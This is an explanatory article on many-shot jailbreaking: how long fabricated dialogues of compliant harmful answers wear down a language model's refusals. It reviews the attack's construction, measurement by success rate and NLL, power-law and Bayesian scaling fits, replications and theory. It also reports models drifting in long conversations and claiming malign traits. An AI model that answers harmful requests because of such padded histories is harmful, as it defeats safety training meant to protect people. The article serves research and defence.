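# Many-shot jailbreaking: how long fabricated dialogue weakens a language model's safety behaviour

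## Fabricated dialogue, safety training and how failure is measured

Many-shot jailbreaking is a way of getting a language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker makes up a long dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, adds the real question at the end, and sends the whole text to the model. A jailbreak is any method of getting round a model's safety behaviour. A shot is one example question with its answer, and a many-shot prompt can contain several hundred.

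The AI company Anthropic made the attack public in April 2024, after briefing other developers. Its paper *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) gives the example of a request for help with building a weapon. A safety-trained model declines this request. It still declines if the prompt first includes one invented exchange in which an assistant explains how to pick a lock, or a handful of such exchanges. After a very large number of them (the researchers tested up to 256), the model answers, even though the wording of the request and the model itself are unchanged.

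That account is based on *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper in which Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested five models from 2023: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. The attack worked on every model in at least one kind of test. Those models are now outdated, but most later work starts from the paper's set-up and measurements.

### What reaches the model

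A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. According to Anthropic, a window held about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay, at the start of 2023, and some held a million or more a little over a year later. The growth was uneven. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) lists limits of 8,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3, 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and a million for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used for harmful requests ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, which is more than eight times Llama 3's limit and a little over half of GPT-4o's.

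A chat model receives the contents of its context window as one continuous run of text. Role tags, usually special tokens used in training, mark which parts come from the system, the user and the assistant. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes how training gives each role a different standing. System text carries the developer's instructions, and the model learns to treat it as authoritative. User text comes from outside and may contain anything, including typos, rudeness and harmful requests. Assistant text is the model's own side of the conversation and the part that training tries to improve. In the training data, it usually shows an assistant doing what the user wants while staying within certain limits.

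Safety training sets those limits. Developers fine-tune the model on example conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests, then apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes the better-scoring kind more likely. The model learns to decline harmful requests, a behaviour called refusal.

The opening for a fabricated exchange lies in how a conversation gets to the model in the first place. A chat model keeps no record of what it wrote a minute ago. Someone has to send the record back. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's current guide for programmers, explains that by default a program sends the full conversation history with each request, the assistant's earlier replies included. It adds: "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude." An invented reply therefore arrives in the same place, behind the same tag, as a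 genuine one. Only its wording could give it away. And if Ackerman and Panickssery have the training right, the model has had little practice at distrusting text in that position, because the assistant text it learned from was nearly always sound. (That last step is an inference. The tags are also not the only thing by which a model tells speakers apart internally.)

### Learning from examples in the prompt

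The explanation for why invented replies change a model's next one usually starts with in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights, the numerical parameters set by training. For example, a model given a list of English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word will supply the French without being told that the task is translation. Researchers first demonstrated the effect in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and it works for arithmetic, summarising and many arbitrary tasks made up on the spot.

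The prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ) followed by a new input x, and the model produces the y that fits the pattern. This description also applies when the pattern is a bad one.

Two papers from 2023 made the point with short prompts. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) sorted the jailbreaks then in circulation into types, including one it named "few-shot hacking", which uses misleading examples to change the meaning of the task. In its illustration, a sentiment-labelling prompt labels a friendly sentence "negative" and a hostile one "positive", then has the model label another friendly sentence. Like the later attack, this uses bad examples to displace the task the developer intended, but it contains no invented assistant and nothing for a model to refuse.

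In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed between one and twenty harmful questions with compliant answers before a harmful request. The examples could be about a different subject from the request. On AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with none without examples, 1% after five examples, 46% after ten and 81% after twenty. Compliance by Vicuna, a small open model, rose from 1% to 87% with ten examples.

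The small models had context windows of 4,096 tokens, which held fifteen examples, or only ten for Llama 2, whose long system message used up part of the space. The short-context attack was already serious in 2023, at least against those models, but the context window limited the number of examples. Anil and colleagues present their work as extending the attack to long contexts. They reserve the term "many-shot" for the long version because, they argue, training at the time could cope with a few shots but not with hundreds. Claude 2.0 fits that description, since five shots had no effect on the tasks where 256 worked consistently.

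### Who can write the history

In 2024, Anil and colleagues wrote that the plain form of the attack needs access to an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, because websites such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not then let users insert dialogue that never took place. APIs still allow this because developers have ordinary reasons to supply or edit the conversation history. They shorten old conversations, move them between models, or write sample replies to show the format they want. For models after its 4.5 generation, Anthropic rejects requests that end with a half-written assistant reply for the model to continue, but developers can still write the assistant messages earlier in the history.

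A user can also type a made-up dialogue into a single message. The model then receives the invented assistant's lines as user text, with or without imitation tags, and this considerably affects how well the attack works.

Long genuine conversations can also wear down a model's behaviour, but they differ from invented dialogue. Anil and colleagues mention Sydney, the model behind Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose conduct drifted over long conversations until the company restricted their length. They suspect that models acting as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps, could drift in similar ways. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) criticises earlier research on attacks for concentrating on single turns and neglecting multi-turn conversations. Many-shot jailbreaking is a single-turn attack in this sense, because the attacker sends the entire dialogue as one query.

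In a real conversation, the model itself wrote every harmful reply in the history, so its safety behaviour must have already failed once before there was a bad example to copy. Any refusals also stay in the record. A fabricated dialogue needs no earlier failure and can show two hundred compliant answers without a single refusal. This makes it useful for isolating the effect of examples, but a poor guide to how often ordinary long conversations lead to harmful replies.

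### Counting harmful answers

The more obvious of the two standard measures is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered by the model, so it depends heavily on the judge.

The crudest judge is a program that looks for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I cannot", and counts every reply without one as a success for the attack. It therefore counts off-topic replies as successes, and it can miss replies that open with an apology and then comply. Wei and colleagues accept that this method may be unreliable, so on AdvBench they also ran a model trained to recognise harmful text and had people settle the cases where the two disagreed. On a second benchmark, HarmBench, they used only that benchmark's own judge model. With no attack, the success rate measured for Vicuna was 1% on AdvBench and 19% on HarmBench. That gap shouldn't be attributed to the judges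 alone, because the benchmarks also contain different requests, but it does make a success rate on one benchmark a poor guide to the rate on the other.

Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 itself to judge whether replies were harmful, prompting it with about a dozen hand-labelled examples. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of a set of 2,000 replies, which is accurate enough when the rates run from near zero to 70%. A 2% error rate could hide a true rate of 0.5%, but the judge found no harmful answers at all in several conditions, so it is unlikely to have mislabelled many plain refusals.

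The definition of failure also changed with the test. Besides harmful requests, the team used innocent questions, where the model fails if it insults the user, and yes/no questions about personality, where it fails if it claims a malign trait such as psychopathy. A model agreeing with a nasty statement about itself is rather different from one explaining how to commit a crime, so a failure rate near 100% on the personality questions does not imply a similar rate on harmful requests.

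*LongSafety* (2024), a project on safety in long contexts, sorts answers into four categories: irrelevant to the question, harmful, harmful with an explanation of the danger at the end, and safe (which includes refusal). To report a single success rate, a team has to decide how to count the irrelevant answers and the harmful ones with a warning. Two teams could count the same answers differently and report different rates without either making a mistake.

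### Scoring one particular answer

Success rates can also miss rare harmful answers. In the results for Claude 2.0, the judge found no harmful answers to requests about violence and hatred at one, two, four or sixteen shots, but rated 0.39% of answers harmful at eight shots and 3.9% at thirty-two. The 0.39% is the smallest non-zero figure in those results and is what one answer in 256 would give, so the results cannot show a lower rate than that.

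Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, gets round this. The experimenter does not wait for the model to produce a harmful answer but takes one that already exists and computes how probable the model holds it to be. Anil and colleagues define the measure as

NLL = E[ −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*) ]

where the q's and a's are the questions and answers in the n shots, q\* is the final request, a\* is a harmful answer to it, and E stands for the average over many such prompts. Lower means more likely. With natural logarithms, an answer of probability one in a hundred has an NLL of 4.6, and one in a thousand gives 6.9. A judge reading a few hundred replies would struggle to tell those two apart from each other, let alone from rarer cases, whereas NLL registers the change at once. On the same requests about violence and hatred, NLL was already falling over the range in which the judge saw next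 to nothing, along a regular curve known as a power law. The authors consider this richer feedback than counting successes, and for spotting a trend early they are surely right. The price is that the model's operator has to disclose the probabilities. Google DeepMind's models did not offer them, so the comparison left those models out.

There is a subtler problem, and it affects how to read nearly every curve in this literature. The answer a\* is one specific text. Since it is a compliant text, its probability is the chance that the model complies at all, multiplied by the chance that it then uses exactly these words. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

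−log P(a\*) = −log P(complies) − log P(this wording, given that it complies)

Only the first term measures safety. For a yes/no question the second is close to zero, because there is hardly more than one way to write "yes", so NLL and success rate measure much the same thing. For an answer several paragraphs long the second term is very large. Claude 2.0's NLLs on harmful requests were in the hundreds even at 64 shots, when the judge already counted between 14% and 37% of answers as harmful. A 30% chance of complying contributes about 1.2 to the total, and even a one-in-a-billion chance contributes only about 21, so nearly all the rest comes from the wording.

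Shots can teach a model wording. In most of these experiments, the scored answer comes from the same source as the answers in the prompt, so it shares their length, layout and tone. With a hundred such answers in the prompt, a model will predict the next one better, whether or not it has become more likely to write one itself.

Ackerman and Panickssery found that the NLL of harmful answers can fall even when the attack doesn't make the model write such answers. They attacked a small Llama 3.1 model after removing the genuine role tags from the input, so the attacker had only imitation tags. The NLL of the harmful answers still fell on all four datasets as shots were added. But when the model wrote its own replies to the longest prompts that would reliably fit, and two other models judged those replies, the jailbreaks had disappeared on three of the four datasets.

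That shows that a falling NLL does not by itself mean a model has started to comply, but it doesn't quite show that the fall was only a matter of style. The replies came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so compliance could become a thousand times more likely and still never appear. One way to test this would be to score a compliant answer written in a style the shots don't share and see whether its NLL also falls.

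## How failure grows with the number of fabricated exchanges

Anil and colleagues measured the growth most fully on Claude 2.0, with prompts of 1 to 256 shots. A model that follows instructions but has had no safety training wrote about 10,000 harmful questions, 2,500 for each of four kinds of use that the large developers' policies forbid, and people checked 200 of each kind. The team took 568 harmless questions from a human-written training collection and the yes/no questions about personality from a public dataset.

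To compare prompts of different lengths fairly, the researchers built the longest prompt for each final request, then made shorter ones by cutting examples from the front. The final request and the examples just before it therefore stayed the same at every length. The table below gives the percentage of Claude 2.0's answers that the judge counted as harmful.

| Shots | Deception | Violent or hateful | Illegal or regulated goods | Discrimination |
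|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 5.86 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 1.95 |
| 32 | 18.36 | 3.91 | 11.72 | 8.20 |
| 64 | 36.72 | 13.67 | 31.25 | 33.20 |
| 128 | 51.17 | 28.91 | 39.84 | 64.45 |
| 205 | 72.66 | 39.06 | 57.42 | 67.58 |

Up to eight fabricated exchanges have almost no effect. With 64, the model answers about a third of the harmful requests in three of the four categories, and with 205 it answers well over half.

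If each figure rests on 256 answers, as the 0.39% suggests, the margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points in the middle of the range. The paper gives no error bars. It argues that the same trend on several datasets is worth more than one very precise measurement. That is reasonable for the trend, but it leaves neighbouring figures hard to compare. For example, the rate for discrimination rises by only three points between 128 and 205 shots, a difference of eight answers, which is too few to tell whether the curve has started to level off. The rates in the other three columns are still rising, and the paper reports no plateau.

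The other two kinds of misbehaviour needed fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the personality questions, it gave the malign answer nearly every time with more than 128 shots.

The personality questions were the only ones given to all five models. Around 128 shots were enough to make each of them claim psychopathic traits. The paper has no figures for GPT-4 on the harmful requests in the table.

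### A smooth curve behind a sudden rise

The table looks as if a threshold lies somewhere between 8 and 32 shots. In a summary on Anthropic's website, Anil and colleagues themselves wrote that harmful answers become more likely once the number of shots passes a certain point. The NLL measurements have no such break. They follow

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

where n is the number of shots. C sets the height of the curve: if K is zero, C is simply the NLL at one shot. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls, since each doubling of n multiplies the part above K by 2^(−α). K is a floor that the curve approaches but never reaches, however many shots the prompt holds.

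With K = 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL = log C − α·log n

which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Its slope is −α and its intercept is log C. On the personality questions, all five models settled onto such a line once the prompt held enough shots.

A smooth fall in NLL can look like a threshold to a judge who only counts harmful answers, because the probability of an answer is e^(−NLL). In an invented model with C = 20, α = 0.6 and K = 0, and a one-word answer so that wording plays no part, the probability of the harmful answer is 0.02% at four shots, 2.3% at 16, 19% at 64 and 49% at 256. A judge reading 256 replies at each shot count would probably find no harmful answers at four shots and about six at 16, and might conclude that there was a threshold in between, even though NLL had followed the same curve since the first example.

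It is less clear why the curve should be a power law. Anil and colleagues offer a toy model, which assumes that a language model condenses each shot into a vector (a list of numbers). One component averages these vectors and passes the result to the layers that produce the answer. The average of n randomly chosen vectors differs from its long-run value by an error that shrinks like 1/√n. These errors are equally likely in every direction, so their first-order effects cancel on average. The remaining effect depends on the square of the error, so it shrinks like 1/n. The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1, and so does the NLL, provided that the limiting probability isn't zero.

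This produces the right family of curves, but it fixes the exponent at 1, whereas fitted exponents vary with the model and the task. The paper leaves testing the mechanism to future work.

### How many shots a target takes

The formula also runs backwards. With K = 0, the number of shots needed to bring the NLL down to a target L is

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

Suppose that α = 0.2 and L = 1, values invented to keep the arithmetic simple. For a one-word answer, L = 1 means a probability of 37%. A model with C = 2 needs 2⁵ = 32 shots to reach that target, and a model with C = 4 needs 4⁵ = 1,024. Doubling C multiplies the number of shots by 32, whatever the target. The difference between the models looks smaller at one shot, where the first gives the harmful answer 14% of the time and the second 1.8%.

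The exponent matters even more. Halving it squares the number of shots:

| | α = 0.4 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 2 | 6 | 32 | 1,024 |
| C = 4 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Whether 1,024 shots amounts to protection depends on the context window. If the 205-shot prompts were the ones that ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, each shot took about 340 tokens, and 1,024 shots would take about 350,000. That far exceeds GPT-4o's window but fits easily in a window of a million tokens. A developer who raises C has therefore gained safety only up to a certain length, and may lose it by offering a longer window. This is why Anil and colleagues care so much about whether safety training changes the exponent or only the intercept. Later researchers disagree with them on this question.

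A floor changes the answer again. With K above zero the formula becomes

n = (C/(L − K))^(1/α)

and it has a solution only if L is larger than K. If the floor lies at or above the target, no number of shots will reach it. A high K would be the best protection of all, since it would hold at any length.

K is also the term that the data determine least precisely. For example, an invented curve with C = 2, α = 0.2 and K = 0 agrees at 1 shot and at 256 shots with another that has C = 1.8, α = 0.246 and K = 0.2. Between those points, they differ by at most about 3%, so nobody could tell them apart on a graph without error bars. But as the prompt grows, the probability approaches 100% on the first curve and never exceeds 82% on the second. A straight line over 256 shots therefore can't establish that enough examples will always overcome a model's training.

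The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a long answer depends mostly on its wording, so a target L does not correspond to any particular chance that the model complies. Anil and colleagues found that the curves for their four categories of harmful request had similar exponents. This might be because the model's resistance weakens at the same rate in each category. But a single model wrote all the example answers, and the tested model could produce the same result by learning that style.

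### What happens at zero shots

The plain formula breaks down just where ordinary use of a model begins. At n = 0 it gives an infinite NLL, meaning that a model without any examples could never produce the harmful answer. Anil and colleagues sometimes describe the intercept as the zero-shot likelihood, but on a logarithmic axis it is the value at one shot. They also tried a bounded power law that repairs this:

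NLL(n) = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

At zero shots this equals C + K, which is finite. The new parameter n_c is roughly the number of shots at which the curve starts to bend. The curve is nearly flat far below n_c and returns to the plain power law far above it, where the 1 in the brackets becomes negligible.

With invented values of n_c = 8, α = 0.2 and K = 0, a single shot lowers the NLL by 2%, eight shots lower it by 13%, and 256 shots halve it. This would explain why some models resist a handful of bad examples but fail after hundreds.

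*Many-shot Jailbreaking* fits the bounded form to results on the psychopathy questions from four sizes of model in a family older than Claude 2.0. The form matches the measurements well even at small n. The paper concedes that this may be only because the form has one more parameter to adjust, which nearly always improves a fit.

### Larger models

Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0 models of several sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning, and measured the NLL of insulting answers. The larger models had larger exponents, meaning they learned faster from the examples and needed fewer of them to reach a given NLL. In the invented table above, raising α from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the number of shots needed from 1,024 to 32. Anil and colleagues called the result particularly concerning because the largest models are also potentially the most harmful.

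Their own appendix makes the pattern look less general. There they fitted a formula with two variables, the number of shots n and the number of parameters N:

NLL(n, N) = C₁·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α₁) + C₂·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α₂)

The first term is the bounded power law. The second replaces the floor K and depends only on model size. In this formula, a larger model starts from a better position but learns from examples with the same exponent α₁ as a smaller one. The formula closely fitted results for models of up to 52 billion parameters on two ordinary benchmarks, TruthfulQA (questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), but it failed on the psychopathy questions.

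Increasing model size raised the exponent for insults but did not change it for two harmless tasks. The insult result is more relevant here, but it shares a weakness of most NLL curves, because a larger model might only be learning the phrasing of the insults faster. Success rates for the same models at each size would help settle this.

### Changing the role tags

Using the insults again, the team tested whether the curve depends on the labels in the dialogue. They swapped the user and assistant tags, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change shifted the intercept but barely changed the slope. Unexpectedly, the altered tags seemed to make the attack more effective. The team suggests that the unusual formats may be less like the conversations used in safety training.

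The tags affect C but hardly change α. This can still matter a good deal in practice, because at α = 0.2 an attacker needs about 60% more shots for the same effect if C is 10% higher.

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result on Llama 3.1 8B, where changing the tags did change the exponent. When they forced the attacker to use imitation tags, generated at random for each prompt, the curve was significantly flatter than with the genuine tags.

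The two experiments may not have changed the same thing. Llama's genuine tags are special tokens that ordinary text cannot reproduce once the host removes them from a user's input. Anil and colleagues say their standard prompts mark the speakers with ordinary words such as "Human" and "Assistant", so their changes replaced words with other words. This could mean that a model adapts to new speaker names within a few exchanges but finds it harder to do without the special tokens. Neither paper tests this directly. The finding that changing the tags does not affect the exponent comes only from Claude 2.0 on one dataset.

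### Attempts to repeat the result

A separate group within the Anthropic team repeated the attack on HarmBench, the public benchmark that Wei and colleagues also used. The group wrote its own code and made some different test-design choices. It sent Claude 2.0 200 harmful requests in six categories through the public API and used GPT-4 as the judge. At 128 shots, the attack succeeded 31% of the time. The highest rate that HarmBench's creators had recorded for any attack on that model was 2%.

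In the original experiment, the rates at 128 shots ranged from 29% to 64%, so 31% is at the low end. The choice of judge may partly explain this. GPT-4 agreed with HarmBench's labels on 91% of 200,000 sample answers, and when they disagreed, it was usually HarmBench that labelled the answer harmful. After reading many of these cases, the group thought GPT-4 was more often right. The group also warned against treating categories with low rates as safe, because the categories with the lowest rates also had the fewest examples in the prompts.

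The paper describes this as an unofficial replication, which seems about right. It rules out a fluke of one codebase or one set of questions, but the result could still be peculiar to Claude 2.0, and the people involved were colleagues.

In a separate project, Ackerman and Panickssery found the power law again on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 target answers at each length, though Panickssery worked on both papers. Their prompts stopped at 48 shots because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens, so their results confirm only the early part of the curve.

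*Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to Italian. The NLL of unsafe answers fell with added shots in every model tested, with clear diminishing returns, as a power law implies. In the invented example with C = 2 and α = 0.2, going from one shot to two lowers the NLL by 0.26, while going from 128 to 256 lowers it by only 0.10 and takes 128 more shots.

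Success rates followed a less regular pattern than NLL. The share of unsafe answers generally rose in the Italian tests, but for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, it dropped at 32 shots. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) tested models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they were vulnerable early on, then less so, then more so again as the context grew. A power law in NLL can only go down, so if the success rate goes up, down and up again, something besides learning from examples must also be affecting the answers. One possible cause is that small models write worse answers of every kind when the prompt gets very long.

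### Rates for newer models

The evidence on recent models is much more limited. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, from May 2026, reports these success rates, in percent, for many-shot prompts with no added defence. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the responses.

| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 43.5 |
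| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 10.2 |

The paper may have mislabelled these figures as 32-shot results. In its separate test of longer prompts, Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 shots, and Qwen reaches 22.0% at 32 shots and 39.5% at 256. The main table may therefore show each model's highest rate instead, so the HarmBench figures for the two small models are safest to read as peaks somewhere between 32 and 256 shots.

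The longer test also included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their rates also rose with the number of shots, but only to 10.7% and 12.1% at 256. Llama's rate was highest at 64 shots, so adding examples did not always increase that model's harmful answers.

The commercial models failed far less often than the two small open ones, although the result on model size might suggest the opposite. The two findings are compatible because Anil and colleagues compared sizes within one family, whereas these models come from different developers and differ in their safety training. Two of them are also accessed through an API, where the provider may filter requests or replies, so a low failure rate may not reflect the model's own behaviour. Anthropic had some mitigations of this general kind in place by April 2024.

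Models that reason at length before they answer may behave differently. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of computation that two reasoning models from 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, could use per answer. More computation made a variety of attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate tended towards zero without any training against the attacks. VentureBeat lists many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks in the study. The researchers also mention important exceptions, so their general finding does not establish a many-shot success rate for either model.

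All these models have since had successors, so the 73% on deception for Claude 2.0 (2023) and the 10.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) do not measure the models that developers now offer.

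## First explanation: the examples tell the model which task it is doing

The fitted curves describe how fast safety behaviour weakens as shots accumulate, but they don't explain why it weakens. One explanation is that the examples change the model's estimate of what kind of text it is continuing. Safety training shows the model many conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests, but its earlier training included plenty of text in which people answer whatever they are asked. When a harmful request appears alone, text like the safety-training conversations is far more probable, and the model refuses. Compliance with a harmful request is rare in those conversations and ordinary in the earlier text, so each example of it in the prompt shifts the odds slightly towards the earlier kind of text.

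On this view, the model is working normally. It continues a harmful dialogue for the same reason that it translates the next English word into French after a list of English words with their French translations. It could still refuse, but the prompt has made refusal unlikely.

### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. One of their examples is a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", and ends with Marie Curie. No ordinary document reads like this. But short biographies usually go from a name to a nationality, so each line fits a pattern from the training data, and GPT-3's most probable completion is "Polish". The paper calls such a pattern a latent concept. The model's prediction is an average over the concepts that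 might lie behind the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. Each example changes the last factor, the probability of a concept given the prompt. Once nearly all of that probability rests on one concept, the model behaves as if someone had told it the task. This is Bayesian inference. It begins with a prior over tasks, the probability of each task before any examples, and revises it according to how well each task predicts the examples.

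Xie and colleagues prove that, as examples accumulate, the model's most probable answer becomes the right one for the concept behind them. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training data exactly, and that the data come from hidden Markov models, random processes that step through unseen states and emit a token at each step. The concept must also occur in the training data, and each example must reveal more about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure.

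The team tested this on small models trained on GINC, about 10 million tokens of synthetic text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt. When the training data came from only one concept, extra examples made no difference. The models also failed to learn from examples of concepts that were absent from the training data.

That last condition is easy to meet in a jailbreak. Models that follow instructions but have had no safety training will answer harmful requests, so "answer everything" is a task the model could very probably do before its developers taught it to refuse.

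Anil and colleagues report a result that fits this account well. Claude 2.0 answered requests about deception when the examples came from every other category, but not when they all concerned discrimination. Compliant answers on a single subject are as good evidence for "answer questions on this subject" as for "answer everything", whereas a mixture of subjects counts against the narrower task. Even with varied examples, the attack was less successful in most categories when the examples left out the category of the final request, so their subject still matters to some extent.

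### A guarantee for long prompts

Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result that seems to make such failures inevitable. According to the result, if a model does Bayesian inference over its context, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour the model is capable of. The result comes from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), and its assumptions are narrower than this summary suggests.

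The paper writes a model's output distribution P as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt (it has nothing to do with the exponent of the power law). The theorem needs α to be above zero. It also needs the two parts to stay distinguishable: on average, each further sentence drawn from P₋ must raise the log-probability of P₋ relative to P₊ by more than some fixed amount β. And P₋ has to behave badly after every possible prompt. The paper scores behaviour from −1 to 1 and calls the upper limit on the bad part's average score γ. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's score to within ε of γ, and its length in sentences is

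(1/β)·(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The weight α appears only inside a logarithm, so if a developer makes the ill-behaved part a million times rarer, the guaranteed length grows by only 13.8/β sentences.

As Wolf and colleagues point out, any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, so the mixture itself assumes very little. The stronger assumption is that the bad part stays bad. If a model answers one harmful request in a thousand because of independent random slips, a record of earlier slips would not make the next one more likely, and the theorem would not apply. A long prompt is therefore guaranteed to work only if the model's rare failures come from a persistent alternative way of behaving, which the theorem assumes and cannot prove.

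Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so the experiments used stand-ins. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to display an undesired trait, then fed the copy's statements to the original model. The original's output grew closer to the copy's, and its behaviour turned bad after about three sentences. The traits concerned agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Both are much milder than a willingness to answer requests about weapons, which may be why three sentences were enough, whereas Claude 2.0 withstood eight complete exchanges on harmful requests.

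The same experiment on a version of the model without safety training gave a β about five times smaller. The team conjectured from this that training with human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, so each instance of bad behaviour has more effect. By the same reasoning, if an assistant almost never complies with harmful requests, a transcript of an assistant complying is strong evidence that a different one is speaking.

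A further theorem in the paper covers conversations in which a user tries to change a model's behaviour turn by turn. The model's early replies most likely come from its well-behaved part. These replies count as evidence for that part, so the user needs more text in total than with a fabricated history, which contains no such replies.

### The Bayesian law for two tasks

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used this idea to derive a curve that is a viable alternative to the power law. Their general version allows any number of tasks, but two are enough here, "answer everything" and "refuse harmful requests".

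Let π be the prior probability of "answer everything". Let a be the probability of a compliant exchange under that task, and r its probability under "refuse". If the n exchanges are identical and independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds on "answer everything" as

odds = (π / (1 − π)) · (a / r)ⁿ

Every exchange multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio, a/r. To predict the next reply, the model averages a and r, weighted by the current probabilities of the two tasks:

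P(compliant reply) = (π·aⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − π)·rⁿ⁺¹) / (π·aⁿ + (1 − π)·rⁿ)

With no examples, the formula equals π·a + (1 − π)·r, so unlike the plain power law, it also works at zero shots. As n grows, it approaches a.

Suppose the prior odds on "answer everything" are one in a million and each shot doubles them. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, the odds are about even after 20 shots. If safety training cuts the prior odds by a factor of a million, the odds are about even after 40 shots. The table shows the probability of "answer everything" in both cases.

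| Shots | Prior odds 1 in 10⁶ | Prior odds 1 in 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | below 0.0001% |
| 15 | 3.2% | below 0.0001% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0001% |
| 25 | 97% | 0.003% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 35 | above 99.9% | 3.3% |
| 40 | above 99.9% | 52% |
| 45 | above 99.9% | 97% |

Both columns show the same rise, the second 20 shots later. A lower prior only delays it.

Better training delays a jailbreak much more under a power law than under the Bayesian law. Suppose a one-word answer has a probability of one in a million at one shot, and the power law has an exponent of 0.5 and no floor. The answer reaches a probability of 50% after about 400 shots. Lowering the starting probability by another factor of a million doubles the intercept and quadruples that number to about 1,600, whereas under the Bayesian law it adds only 20 shots. Lowering the prior only delays failure under either law, so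 lasting protection would have to come from the likelihood ratio. If the invented history were no more probable under "answer everything" than under "refuse", the ratio would be 1, and no number of shots would change the odds.

The ratio of 2 in this example is a problem because it implies that an assistant following the "refuse" task still complies half as often as one that answers everything. If it complied once in a thousand times, the ratio would be close to 1,000, and two shots would bring prior odds of one in a million to about even. But Claude 2.0 hardly changed over eight shots. For a ratio of 1,000 to give even odds at 64 shots, the prior odds would have to be an absurdly small one in 10¹⁹².

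Arora and colleagues allow for weaker evidence by multiplying n by a fitted constant called the efficiency coefficient. They justify it by pointing out that models read token by token and that some examples are more informative than others. A coefficient of 0.1 turns a ratio of 1,000 per shot into a ratio of almost exactly 2. The constant makes the curve flexible enough to fit real models, but Bayes' rule for independent examples doesn't justify counting a shot as a tenth of an example, since an ideal learner with the right likelihoods would count each one in full.

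### Suppressing a behaviour and bringing it back

For their first experiments, Arora and colleagues built their own version of the GINC data, with five tasks that were equally common in training. They trained models with one to sixteen layers, using about the same amount of computation for each. Only models with at least three layers learned from examples in the prompt. When the team fitted the Bayesian law to their results, the estimated priors were roughly equal, matching the tasks' equal frequency in training. The efficiency coefficient rose with the length of the examples. These results suggest that the fitted values can measure what they are named for, at least when the data come from a fixed set of tasks.

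The team then suppressed four of the tasks by fine-tuning the models on the fifth alone. This is a simplified version of safety training followed by many-shot jailbreaking, since examples in the prompt can then be used to try to restore a suppressed task. After a modest amount of fine-tuning, the prior moved abruptly to the favoured task, while the models' knowledge of the others (the probability they gave to correct examples of each task) stayed much the same. Longer fine-tuning reduced that knowledge too. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved and before examples stopped restoring the suppressed tasks. In these experiments, fine-tuning could remove a behaviour for good, but this took much more training than hiding it.

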